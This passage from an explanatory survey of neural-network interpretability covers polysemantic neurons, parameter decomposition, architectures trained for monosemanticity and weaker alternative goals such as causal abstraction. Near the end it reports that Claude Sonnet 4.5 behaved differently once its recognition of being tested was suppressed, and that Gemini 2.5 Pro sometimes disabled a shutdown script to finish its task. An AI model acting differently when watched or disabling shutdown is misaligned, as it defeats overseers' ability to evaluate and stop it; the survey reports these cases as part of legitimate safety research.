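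Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), describes another case, a neuron that responds mainly to Colorado and rarely to tornadoes. The description "words that end in -ado" would cover both, but it also predicts that the neuron responds to "avocado" and "desperado". If it doesn't, listing Colorado and tornadoes separately is the better description.

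A neuron therefore counts as polysemantic if a list of unrelated descriptions predicts its responses to new inputs better than any single description does. A single description shouldn't count if it has to be as long as the list to predict equally well, since it would effectively be a list.

We also need to check the people who write the descriptions. We can add together the recorded activations of two unrelated neurons and present the sum as one neuron. If the describers find one main function for these fake neurons as often as for real ones, their standard is too loose.

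Tigges and colleagues test descriptions of neurons by detection (whether a description picks out the inputs on which a neuron fires), simulation (whether it predicts the activations) and input synthesis (whether someone can use it to write inputs that activate the neuron). They compare neurons with random directions and conclude that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe concisely. They sort each neuron's activity into one or more modes, which allows for neurons with several functions. However, a random direction mixes many neurons, so directions that mix only two would be a harder control.

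Passing these tests wouldn't answer Nanda's other objection, that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. Hindustan Times illustrates this with a neuron for pointed objects that forms part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Cammarata expects understanding to accumulate, because every neuron that researchers explain constrains the explanations of the neurons connected to it. He thinks a whole network may even be easier to understand than one chosen part of it, though he calls the most optimistic version of this highly speculative. In a model with a million neurons, the 2–4% of poles that nobody yet understands would still come to between 40,000 and 80,000.

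### Taking the weights apart

Neurons can't be the units of a whole language model, because attention layers don't have any. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, expects researchers to need several tools. In Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, he describes MLP layers as already fairly tractable and suggests parameter decomposition for attention.

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced it in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), with a method called attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). They want components that are faithful to the original weights, of which the network needs as few as possible on any input, and each of which is as simple as possible. If $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $P_c$ for one component, training minimises a loss of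 roughly this form:

$$\Big\lVert \theta-\sum_c P_c\Big\rVert^2+\beta\,D\big(f_\theta(x),f_{\kappa(x)}(x)\big)+\gamma\sum_{c \in S(x)}R(P_c)$$

The first term is zero when the components add up exactly to the original weights. To compute the second, the method estimates how much each component matters on the input $x$, keeps only the most important ones, $S(x)$, and adds them to make a smaller set of weights, $\kappa(x)$. $D$ measures how much the network's output with these weights differs from its original output. The third term, $R$, penalises complicated components. A component is simple if its matrices have low rank, meaning they read from and write to few directions.

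The triangle example from the start shows how this differs from splitting a network into neurons. Its weights store three features in two neurons:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1 & -0.5 & -0.5\\ 0 & 0.87 & -0.87\end{pmatrix}$$

Each row of the matrix belongs to a neuron and each column to a feature. If we split the matrix by columns, each feature needs only one part, whereas if we split it by rows, feature B needs both parts because both neurons store some of it. If we keep only the column for A, both when storing the features and when reading them back, we get readings of 1, 0 and 0. The full network gives the same result because ReLU sets its two false readings of −0.5 to zero. The split by columns is therefore faithful, and it uses one simple component for each feature present.

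APD found components of this kind in Elhage and colleagues' toy model, which represents five features in two dimensions. It also separated the mechanisms of a network that computes 100 simple functions with 50 neurons, and of another that spreads each function over two layers. The researchers knew in advance which mechanisms to expect, so they could check whether APD had found them. But APD required a lot of computation, since each component is as large as the whole network, and its results were sensitive to the training settings.

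Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) addressed both problems in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. They split every weight matrix into pieces of rank one, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. For a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, such a piece takes 2,000 numbers to store instead of a million. Small additional networks estimate how important each piece is on a given input, as a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies each piece by

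$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 stays as it is, while a piece with an importance of 0 can take any strength from nothing to full. The output has to stay nearly the same whatever the random numbers are, and a penalty keeps the importances low.

Scaling pieces by random amounts helps reveal those that only seem unimportant. Suppose two pieces add 5 and −5 to the same output. Switching both off changes nothing, but multiplying the first by 0.3 and the second by 0.8 gives 1.5 − 4 = −2.5 instead of 0, so the two can't both count as irrelevant during training.

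This method recovered the expected mechanisms in slightly larger toy models than APD could handle. Christensen and Riggs then adapted it to transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025). They recovered a known two-step circuit in a toy model and found pieces related to golf and basketball in GPT-2 small. GPT-2 small, with about 124 million weights, is the largest network in these three papers, but finding a few recognisable pieces in it is much weaker evidence than recovering a full set of known mechanisms.

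The analyst still has to decide how to weigh the simplicity of the components against the number needed at once. A single component that contains all the weights is perfectly faithful, and the network never needs more than one, but it is as complicated as the network itself. Splitting it makes the components simpler but increases the number needed at once. The analyst also has to decide how much the output may change and how to group rank-one pieces into larger mechanisms.

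The best way to split a layer's weights into components can also depend on the data. Suppose a layer simply copies $p$ and $q$. We can split its weights into one piece for $p$ and one for $q$, or into one for $p+q$ and one for $p-q$. Both splits add up to the same weights, and every piece has rank one. If most inputs contain only $p$ or only $q$, the first split needs one piece at a time and the second needs two. If $p$ and $q$ are usually equal, their difference is usually zero, so the second split needs only one piece and the first needs two.

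Parameter decomposition could also test the case for neurons, because its objective doesn't refer to neurons. If they are the natural units of an MLP layer, the pieces it finds there should mostly match single neurons. They couldn't match in the toy network with 100 functions, because it had only 50 neurons.

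## Training networks to be monosemantic

Researchers can change a network's training or architecture to encourage neurons with a single meaning. Cammarata's results for the last layer of InceptionV1 suggest that design matters, because an improved architecture of the same size was much easier to interpret. But a network whose neurons appear more monosemantic may still mix features in places that nobody measured.

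### Equal loss with different neurons

*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* describes small networks that learn to undo a compression. Each input starts as a list of 512 features, about eight of them present, which a fixed random matrix compresses into 64 numbers. The network has to recover the features from these numbers with a single layer of neurons, usually 1,024.

To calculate the monosemanticity score described earlier, the researchers switched on one feature at a time at full strength. If $h(F_j)$ is a neuron's activation when only feature $j$ is present, its score is essentially

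$$r = \frac{\max_j h(F_j)}{\sum_j \max(0, h(F_j))}$$

A neuron that responds at 0.6 to one feature, 0.3 to a second and 0.1 to a third scores 0.6.

Even a score of 1 doesn't guarantee that a neuron responds to only one feature, because the test presents features one at a time. Suppose a neuron adds 1 for feature A and 0.4 each for B and C, subtracts 0.5, and applies ReLU. Presented alone, A produces an activation of 0.5, while B and C each produce 0, so the neuron scores 1. But B and C together produce 0.3 without A.

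The researchers trained networks that differed only in learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and all of them reached the same loss. At low learning rates, many neurons were polysemantic. At the highest, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron each, and another five had two. The task therefore has several solutions with the same loss, and the learning rate affects which one training finds. The researchers tentatively think that no path of equal loss connects these solutions, so a network at one would not drift to another.

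The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, which probably help them filter out interference from other features. The researchers therefore tried starting every bias near −1. At first no neuron fired, so there was no gradient to train on. They let the biases decay towards zero until some neurons became active and ordinary training could begin. This produced mostly monosemantic networks at every learning rate, with about the same loss as before.

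These networks have 16 neurons for each input dimension, while a standard transformer layer has about four. Networks that started with negative biases did slightly better than ordinary ones when they had more neurons than the 512 features, and slightly worse when they had 256 to 512 neurons. Extra neurons also require more computation. Removing connections at random to reduce the computation raised the loss so much that fully connected layers did better for the same amount of computation. The method also depends on few features being present at once. When about 128 were present, twice the number of input dimensions, almost no monosemantic neurons remained.

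Even the most monosemantic networks still had 65 highly polysemantic neurons, one more than their 64 input dimensions. Networks with 32 input dimensions had 33, and those with 128 had 130. These neurons mainly compute a linear function that adjusts the network's confidence in its output. Training therefore concentrated the polysemanticity in a small group of neurons without eliminating it.

### An activation function that favours few neurons

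Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to discourage polysemanticity in transformer language models by changing the activation function. Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1, with much larger fractions for larger numbers. A softmax linear unit (SoLU) multiplies each number by its fraction:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \mathrm{softmax}(x)$$

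The vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) have the same length, but SoLU turns the first into about (3.79, 0, 0, 0) and the second into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The first keeps 95% of its length and the second only 25%. A feature on one neuron's axis is therefore stronger after SoLU than a feature spread over four neurons.

Used alone, SoLU made neurons seem much more interpretable, but the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller. The team recovered the lost performance by adding layer normalisation after SoLU. Layer normalisation subtracts the average of a list of numbers from each number and divides the results by the list's standard deviation, which removes differences in overall size.

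But normalisation also undoes much of the suppression. SoLU turns (1, 1, 0, 0) into about (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0), a vector only a seventh as long as (3.79, 0, 0, 0). Normalisation turns these two vectors into (1, 1, −1, −1) and about (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58), which both have length 2. Later layers can receive a spread-out feature at full strength, while an analyst who inspects the neurons before normalisation sees only weak activations.

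Team members judged 60 neurons from each model without knowing which model they came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron and called it interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, SoLU with normalisation raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters, the share rose only from 33% to 42%. Performance was about the same as without SoLU.

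To test whether normalisation let other features through, one researcher sorted about 1,000 examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right". Weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to these words after normalisation than before. He did not sort the examples blind, so the result is only suggestive, but we would expect it if other features were passing through as small activations. Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about their interpretability test because it covered only strong activations. An architecture that makes strong activations cleaner can score well on such a test even if its weak activations still mix features.

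### Cutting most of the connections

A newer approach limits the connections between neurons. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models at OpenAI in which most weights are exactly zero. If each neuron can read from and write to only a few places, the network has less room to spread a concept over many neurons. After each training step, the researchers kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number kept, to about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also allowed only about a quarter of activations to be nonzero.

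The models learned to write Python code. The researchers tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it well while every other neuron and channel stayed fixed at its average activation. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on its training data. Disabling only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

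The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes (neurons and channels) and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and the second's to copy its type to the end of the string. The main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so they may have other uses. Only some of the circuit's nodes are exactly monosemantic across all the training data.

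Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text, and a high average indicates a nested list. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The full model did make this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. Because the researchers predicted the failure from the circuit before testing for it, the result is better evidence for their explanation than labels that merely fit the examples.

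The sparse models required 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability. Making a model sparser without changing its size gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights gives both smaller circuits and better predictions. Gao and colleagues could not preserve interpretability beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still describe this as a challenge.

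Later models of about the same total size are less sparse. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses models of about 416 million parameters that predict the next step of a proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. In its sparsest models, 90% of the weights are zero. The remaining 42 million or so nonzero weights are about 100 times as many as a model of this size would have at OpenAI's highest sparsity.

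Small circuits don't guarantee monosemantic parts. For more complex tasks, Gao and colleagues found that concepts were often spread over several nodes that also had other functions. They suggest that much wider models might fix this, but that a little superposition may be inherently useful.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether single weights have one describable use across all of a model's training data. They removed one weight at a time and had a language model write rules for where the predictions changed. They then restored the weight only where a rule applied. The rule passed if this recovered at least 75% of the weight's effect, restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most 25%, and the rule covered no more than half of the text.

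About 15% of the nonzero weights sampled from OpenAI's model reliably passed on fresh text. The fairest comparison is between two models of children's stories with the same architecture, where 9.6% passed in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one. Sparsity clearly helps, but most of the nonzero weights still had no reliable short description. From a rule that passes, we learn only when a weight matters, and we may still not know what it does there.

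### Limiting the number of active neurons

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) applies the TopK rule used in some SAEs to the language model itself. The five-layer model was trained on short children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can contribute for each token.

To test the neurons, the researchers had a language model describe what activates each one, then use the description to predict whether new examples would activate it. The predictions were 86.6% accurate for the sparse model, compared with 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss and 66.7% for a dense model of the same width. Guessing would give 50%. Width alone explains little of the gain. However, the active examples included strong activations more often than weak ones, so the test may miss some mixing of concepts in the weak ones.

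The circuits were also small. For 14 of 15 additional prompts, 50 or fewer neurons reproduced at least 95% of the probability that the full model assigned to its answer. The median across the prompts was 12 neurons.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained a dense layer to imitate one of the sparse layers. Each of its neurons combined about 150 neurons from the sparse layer. This supports the idea that polysemanticity can come from compressing many specialised units into fewer neurons.

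Because the researchers know which neurons produce each layer's output, they can check whether an SAE finds them. They trained one with 8,192 latents, eight active at a time, to match the layer's neurons. On average, the closest latent to a neuron's output direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.465. A transcoder, which predicts the layer's output from its input, reached 0.709. The right dictionary size and number of active latents were therefore not enough for the SAE to recover the neurons, though they had been enough in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic data.

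### Almost orthogonal features

Another proposal is to reduce the overlap between features so that changing one doesn't disturb the others. If two features' directions have a cosine similarity of 0.3, adding 10 units along the first also adds 3 units along the second. If the directions were at right angles, it would add none.

Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, started with an existing language model and a trained SAE. They trained the SAE further with an extra penalty on overlap:

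$$\lambda \sum_{i<j} (d_i \cdot d_j)^2$$

Here $d_i$ and $d_j$ are two dictionary directions. The researchers then held the dictionary fixed, inserted the SAE halfway through the model, and trained small adjustments to the rest of the model so that it worked with the SAE's output.

The directions can only be almost orthogonal, because the dictionary has 65,536 of them and the model, Gemma-2-2B, has 2,304 dimensions. Even in the best possible arrangement, the typical overlap between two directions is about 0.02. Superposition remains, but with less interference between any two features.

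To test the method, the researchers found 12 latents for men's first names and swapped one for another in 30 arithmetic problems. With the strongest penalty, the model used the new name in 74.9% of cases, compared with 62.2% without it. The model solved the problems about as well either way. But the name doesn't affect the answer to these problems, so the test can't show whether the method isolates concepts that matter to the reasoning.

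Other measures gave mixed results. The researchers compared which latents were active before and after each swap, using a score that is lower when the swap disturbs fewer of them. The score was 0.222 without the penalty and slightly lower, 0.214, with the strongest one, but it was higher at two weaker settings (0.254 and 0.235).

A latent may not have a single meaning even if an intervention on it is well isolated. When the researchers replaced a latent for "Mike" with one for aquariums, the model called the character "Aquaman". The label "aquariums" describes what activates this latent, but we wouldn't have known from it that the latent could supply a superhero's name.

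### Effects on performance and robustness

Whether monosemanticity harms performance depends partly on what the comparison holds fixed. SoLU without normalisation made models perform worse than others of the same size, and sparse weights greatly increase the computation needed for a given ability. But monosemanticity did not harm the toy networks' performance when they had more neurons than features. When trained to compute absolute values instead of recovering features, the more monosemantic networks had lower loss.

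A wider layer can also compensate for fewer active neurons. Korznikov and colleagues estimated from 35 small models that reducing the active neurons from 64 to eight requires a layer about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same loss. Nobody knows whether this ratio holds for large models.

Researchers also disagree about whether training should encourage monosemanticity. Some have proposed suppressing monosemantic neurons to improve performance. *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* argues that this benefit doesn't hold across models, and reports better results from instead penalising correlations between activations while training models on human preferences.

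However, uncorrelated neurons can still be polysemantic. If features A, B, C and D occur independently, a neuron that responds to A and B is uncorrelated with one that responds to C and D. So if reducing correlation improves a network, that is only weak evidence that monosemanticity itself helps.

The effect on robustness is also unsettled. An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that causes a model to make a mistake. Miller and colleagues cite a hypothesis that superposition makes models vulnerable to these inputs, perhaps because a change can exploit the overlap between features. They suggest that more orthogonal features might make models more robust, but they didn't test this. A mechanism can also be understandable and still fragile. Understanding the bracket circuit helped researchers find its weakness, but it didn't stop the model from making the mistake.

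### Where polysemanticity could have moved

Researchers usually check the part of a network that their method changes, so they could miss features mixed elsewhere, such as in the residual stream, the running state to which every layer adds its output. The table below lists places to check for each method.

| What to check | Toy networks with negative biases | SoLU with normalisation | Sparse weights | Few active neurons | Almost orthogonal latents |
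|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small activations | The score misses responses to combinations | Probably contain other features | About a quarter of activations remain | Eight of 8,192 neurons remain | 20 of 65,536 latents remain |
| Normalisation | None | Restores spread-out features | Keeps zeros at zero but rescales other values | None directly after the neurons | No special constraint |
| Residual stream | None | No special constraint | Few connections, but the stream itself can be dense | 8,192 neurons per layer write to 256 dimensions | Constrained at one point |
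| Attention | None | No special constraint | Sparse | No special constraint | Adjusted, but not for monosemanticity |
| Added width | 1,024 neurons for 512 features | None | Wider models give better results | Eight times as wide as a dense layer with equal loss | 65,536 latents |
| What remains unexplained | 65 polysemantic neurons | About 40% of neurons, or 58% in the largest model | About 85% of the nonzero weights tested | Descriptions get 13% of examples wrong | The adjusted model may compensate for SAE errors |

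SoLU provides the clearest evidence of relocation, because the features that disappeared from the strong activations seem to have survived in the weak ones. The other sparse methods offer better evidence of a real reduction, because a neuron that TopK switches off can't pass on a weak signal and a zero weight removes a connection entirely. Widening a network can separate two features by giving each its own neuron, so it isn't relocation in the same sense, though it leaves an analyst with more neurons to study.

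The residual stream is harder to make monosemantic. The neurons in one layer of the Sparse Transformer write in 8,192 directions to a stream with 256 dimensions, so the directions must overlap even if every neuron has a single meaning. An analyst might understand each neuron and still be unable to tell which neurons produced a given state of the stream.

Researchers could test for relocation more directly by writing a description of each neuron and then setting the neuron's activation to zero wherever the description doesn't apply, even where the activation is weak. If the model's predictions become much worse, the model was using activity that the descriptions left out. If the predictions barely change, the descriptions cover most of what the neurons contribute, but the model could still mix features in its attention layers, which would need a separate test.

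## Weaker goals proposed in place of strict monosemanticity

Strict monosemanticity requires a complete set of units, each with one meaning that holds throughout the network. Neither SAEs nor networks trained for the purpose have produced such a set. Several groups have proposed weaker goals.

### Units for a stated task and grain

The smallest change is to require that each unit have a single meaning only for a stated task and level of detail, as the two-criterion definition does. The argument that any unit can be split then no longer applies, because a split that doesn't help with the task doesn't count. Adopting this goal means giving up the idea of one decomposition for the whole network.

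A set of units chosen for one task may not suit another, as research on numbers shows. Language models often place numbers along a curve, and earlier work found that they use a helix for addition. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad et al., 2026) studied how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct picks the larger of two numbers. The model's activations again followed a curve, but it compared the numbers by their positions along straight directions, one for each number. An analyst therefore needs two directions to explain comparison but may need the whole curve to explain addition. If she doesn't yet know what she is looking for, she can't name a task to choose units for.

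### Units that recur across training runs

Another proposal is to trust a unit only if it reappears when researchers repeat the training from a different random start. This goal isn't defined in terms of meaning, so it avoids the objections about human concepts and labels. Researchers can measure success by matching each latent in one run with the most similar latent in another. Leask and colleagues used a similar method and found counterparts for 94% of latents.

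Latents can fail this test even when both runs have found the same thing. Suppose the activations lie on a circle, and one SAE covers it with three latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, while a second run places its latents at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each latent's closest match has a cosine similarity of only 0.5, yet both sets span the same plane and can reconstruct every point exactly. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) suggests that some of the instability reported for SAEs arises this way. The test should therefore check whether the plane recurs, rather than the individual latents. The subspaces it compares have to be small, though, because the whole activation space recurs in every run.

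A unit can also recur because of the method used to find it. Principal component analysis always returns the same directions on the same data, but they usually mix features. Absorption should also recur, because it lowers the training loss. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) argues more generally that each kind of autoencoder assumes a particular geometry, and that its latents reflect that assumption rather than the structure of the data. Agreement between methods with different assumptions is therefore better evidence than agreement between runs of one method.

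Researchers can sometimes prove that different training runs must find the same units. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a kind of SAE trained on pairs of texts that differ in a few concepts. Under its assumptions, every successful run finds the same concepts, apart from their order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the training pairs, the method can't separate them. The guarantee covers only concepts that vary independently in the data, and these may differ from what varies independently in the network.

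### Subspaces and curves as units

A unit could also have several dimensions. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into two parts that vary independently or are never active together. A plane that stores latitude and longitude is reducible if the two vary independently. A set of directions, one for each dog breed, is also reducible because only one breed is active at a time.

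Their main example of an irreducible feature is the day of the week, which some language models represent as a circle. If Monday is at (1, 0), Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). The horizontal coordinate $h$ can't distinguish Tuesday from Sunday. On this circle, going forward two days is a rotation of about 103 degrees, and the new horizontal coordinate depends on both old ones:

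$$h' = -0.22\,h - 0.97\,v$$

An analyst would struggle to find a sensible meaning for $h$ or the vertical coordinate $v$ separately, but together they represent the day of the week.

Engels and colleagues found such circles by grouping the latents of an SAE for GPT-2 into 1,000 clusters with similar directions, then scoring how irreducible each cluster was. The clusters for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. To test whether models use the circle for days, they posed problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49. They then moved Mistral's activation to another day's point on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation. GPT-2 also has the circle but solved only 8 of the 49 problems, so a clear shape in the activations doesn't establish that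 a model can calculate with it.

**Many latents on one curve.** Treating the curve as the unit helps with feature splitting, because extra latents on the same curve no longer count as extra units. The sparsity penalty in an SAE favours adding these latents, because it falls as they get closer together. If neighbouring latents are an angle $\varphi$ apart on a circle of radius 1, exactly reconstructing a point halfway between them takes a total activation of $1/\cos(\varphi/2)$. This is 1.41 with four evenly spaced latents, 1.08 with eight, and 1.01 with 24.

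*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* reports that SAEs trained on a circle kept lowering their loss in this way with dozens of latents. In a simulation where the most common feature was a curve of this kind, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, because most of its latents went to the curve. Nobody knows whether this happens in real models. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, extra latents stopped helping early on. The weekday clusters in GPT-2 vary like this and look more like a cone than a circle, which is mildly reassuring.

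Bhalla and colleagues say that an SAE captures a curve if a small, fixed group of latents spans it and is active at every point, and tiles the curve if different latents cover different stretches. The SAEs they examined mixed the two, dividing some stretches more finely than necessary and covering others with several redundant latents, so researchers have to reassemble the curve. Grouping latents by direction isn't always enough, since latents on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead look for latents that tend to fire together or tend not to, but they warn that this is unreliable when a latent responds to several things.

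**Where to divide a plane.** If a plane is the unit, an analyst no longer has to choose between describing it by $p$ and $q$ or by $p+q$ and $p-q$, but requiring the plane to be irreducible brings the choice back. Suppose $p$ and $q$ are each 1 or −1, independently of each other. That independence makes the plane reducible. The plane is also reducible because $p+q$ and $p-q$ are never active together, since the difference is zero when $p$ and $q$ are equal and the sum is zero when they are not. The definition therefore requires dividing the plane but allows two ways of doing it. Engels and colleagues acknowledge other limits, namely that their definition is purely statistical and that real features meet it only to a degree.

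Treating the weekday circle as a continuous curve also suggests that the points between Monday and Tuesday mean something. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in *Spokes, not a Ring*, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, by moving an early activation around the circle in equal steps. The model's output changed little near each day and quickly in between, as if it were switching between states.

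The gaps between days on the circle also did not seem to store the time of day. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early" and "very late" shift a day towards its neighbours. Gupta and colleagues saw such shifts too, but clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases like "very rainy" moved a day about as far as clock times did. Moving an activation along the circle had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted for a train, while an equally large change in a direction off the circle shifted the prediction by one to two hours.

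Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. A dictionary with one latent per day would describe those states well, but someone reading the labels one at a time would miss the calendar order, which matters for adding days. Whether the day or the circle is the better unit depends on what the researcher wants to explain.

### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction starts from an explanation rather than from a set of units. The analyst writes a simple program, called a high-level model, and proposes which part of the network corresponds to each variable in the program. The proposal is correct if changing a part of the network affects the network's output in the same way that changing the matching variable affects the program's output.

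The usual test is an interchange intervention. We run the network on one input and save the activation of the part in question. Then we run it on a second input, but replace that part's activation with the saved one. We make the same swap in the program and compare its output with the network's.

Suppose a network has to name the larger of two numbers. Program A works out the larger value and prints it. Program B works out which position holds the larger number, then copies the number from that position. They give the same answer to every ordinary question, so we can't tell them apart by watching the network answer correctly. Swapping the result of each program's comparison separates them:

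| Save the result from | Insert it into | Program A answers | Program B answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 10 | 3 and 10 | 60 | 3 |
| 4 and 12 | 3 and 10 | 12 | 10 |
| 5 and 10 | 3 and 10 | 10 | 10 |

Hindupur and colleagues describe a swap like the one in the top row. Qwen answered 3, so its activations carried the position of the larger number, not its value. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps in which the network gives the answer the program predicts. This accuracy depends on which swaps we try. If all of them were like the one in the bottom row, both programs would score the same.

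The researchers then traced the comparison through the network. One attention head copies the first number to the position of the second, where the model adds the two representations. Some neurons in the same layer compare the numbers only within limited ranges, and neurons in the next layer combine the results. Twelve neurons do most of the comparing, and holding them fixed greatly weakened the effect of a swap. An analyst could follow this account without finding one everyday concept for each of the twelve neurons.

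Causal abstraction fits Smith's view that meaning depends on use, because it identifies a variable by its effects. It also doesn't need a short name for the variable, as long as the program defines it. But the program describes only one task, and the same neurons may do something quite different in another.

It also doesn't single out one explanation. A program with no internal variables, which just maps each question to the network's answer, passes trivially, and more detailed programs may pass too. Joshi and colleagues argue that evidence can only narrow the possibilities to a group of explanations that the available interventions can't distinguish. They compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. When researchers search for the directions that make swaps work best, as Hindupur and colleagues did for some of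 their swaps, giving the search more freedom makes it easier for a wrong program to pass. The swaps should therefore include inputs that the search didn't use.

### Keeping whatever works

In late 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's interpretability team had stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering. The team now picks a proxy task, an objective test on current models that stands in for a larger safety goal. The team then tries the simplest methods first and keeps whichever does best on the task.

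The post's main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The usual tests found no misaligned behaviour, but the model had become better at recognising when it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the activations, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better.

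Some problems can be solved without decomposing the network. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, it always complied.

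The team reached this position partly through its own work on SAEs. It spent much of 2024 reducing reconstruction error at a given sparsity, but later could not say how useful a lower error was. It learned more by testing SAEs on tasks. Google DeepMind still considers SAEs useful for finding things in a model that nobody thought to look for.

None of the objections to single meanings apply to this goal, because it doesn't require units to have meanings. Adopting it also means giving up any claim that the parts belong to the network. A method fails if a simpler one does the task better, but a method that succeeds can still be misleading. For example, a lie detector that only responds when a model writes "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a benchmark and miss real deception. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* adds that this standard selects methods for beating simple baselines,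 whether or not they produce any understanding.

### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, defends the older goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares pragmatic methods to finding a bug by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which can reveal several mistaken assumptions at once. He also argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working, which matters because future systems may be very different from current ones.

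Gao argues that ambitious work can be tested objectively. One test he suggests is to replace a model's activations with ones predicted from the written explanations, then check whether the model performs as well as before. He says every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise, so for now they have to use weaker tests and gradually make them harder.

A commenter on the essay doubted that full understanding is attainable, because an AI system contains more detail than a person can hold in mind. Even answering a single question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the network that could make the answer wrong. Gao's side could settle for more reliable but uncertain answers, but the commenter saw little difference between that and the pragmatic programme.

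The two sides do disagree about small models. Gao thinks a fully interpretable GPT-1 would teach researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2. Google DeepMind's team worries that models of that size have quirks that won't carry over to frontier systems, and wants stronger reasons before studying them. The team doesn't ask others to abandon ambitious work, but it would judge that work by its results on tasks. That standard could undervalue research that takes many years to produce results, and the team accepts that undirected research may produce more of the biggest breakthroughs.

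### How much of the strict goal remains

| Goal | Does it fix a unique answer? | Does it need a human-readable name? | Can it be shown to fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One meaning for a stated task and grain | No, the units change with the task | No, but the analyst must be able to state the task | Yes, if a split improves the explanation enough |
| Recurrence across runs | At most for one method and data set | No | Yes, if another run finds different units |
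| Irreducible subspaces and curves | No, some planes divide in two ways | No | Partly, because irreducibility comes in degrees |
| Causal abstraction | No, several programs can pass | No, but the program must define each variable | Yes, if it predicts the wrong output after a swap |
| Best results on a task | No | No | Yes, if a simpler method does better |
| Full understanding | Not necessarily | It needs explanations people can understand | Yes, and current methods fail the strictest tests |

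Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. Recurrence keeps a form of uniqueness, irreducibility keeps a form of atomicity, and Gao's programme keeps completeness. Each goal alone is weaker than the strict one, but combining them largely restores it. Engels and colleagues come close to combining them by proposing that activations are sums of many irreducible features. These features can have more than one dimension, but they are still indivisible and together account for the whole activation.

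Causal abstraction still requires a part of the network to carry a single causal variable, but only within one task. This is much easier to satisfy, since the same part can carry a different variable in another task without making the explanation wrong.

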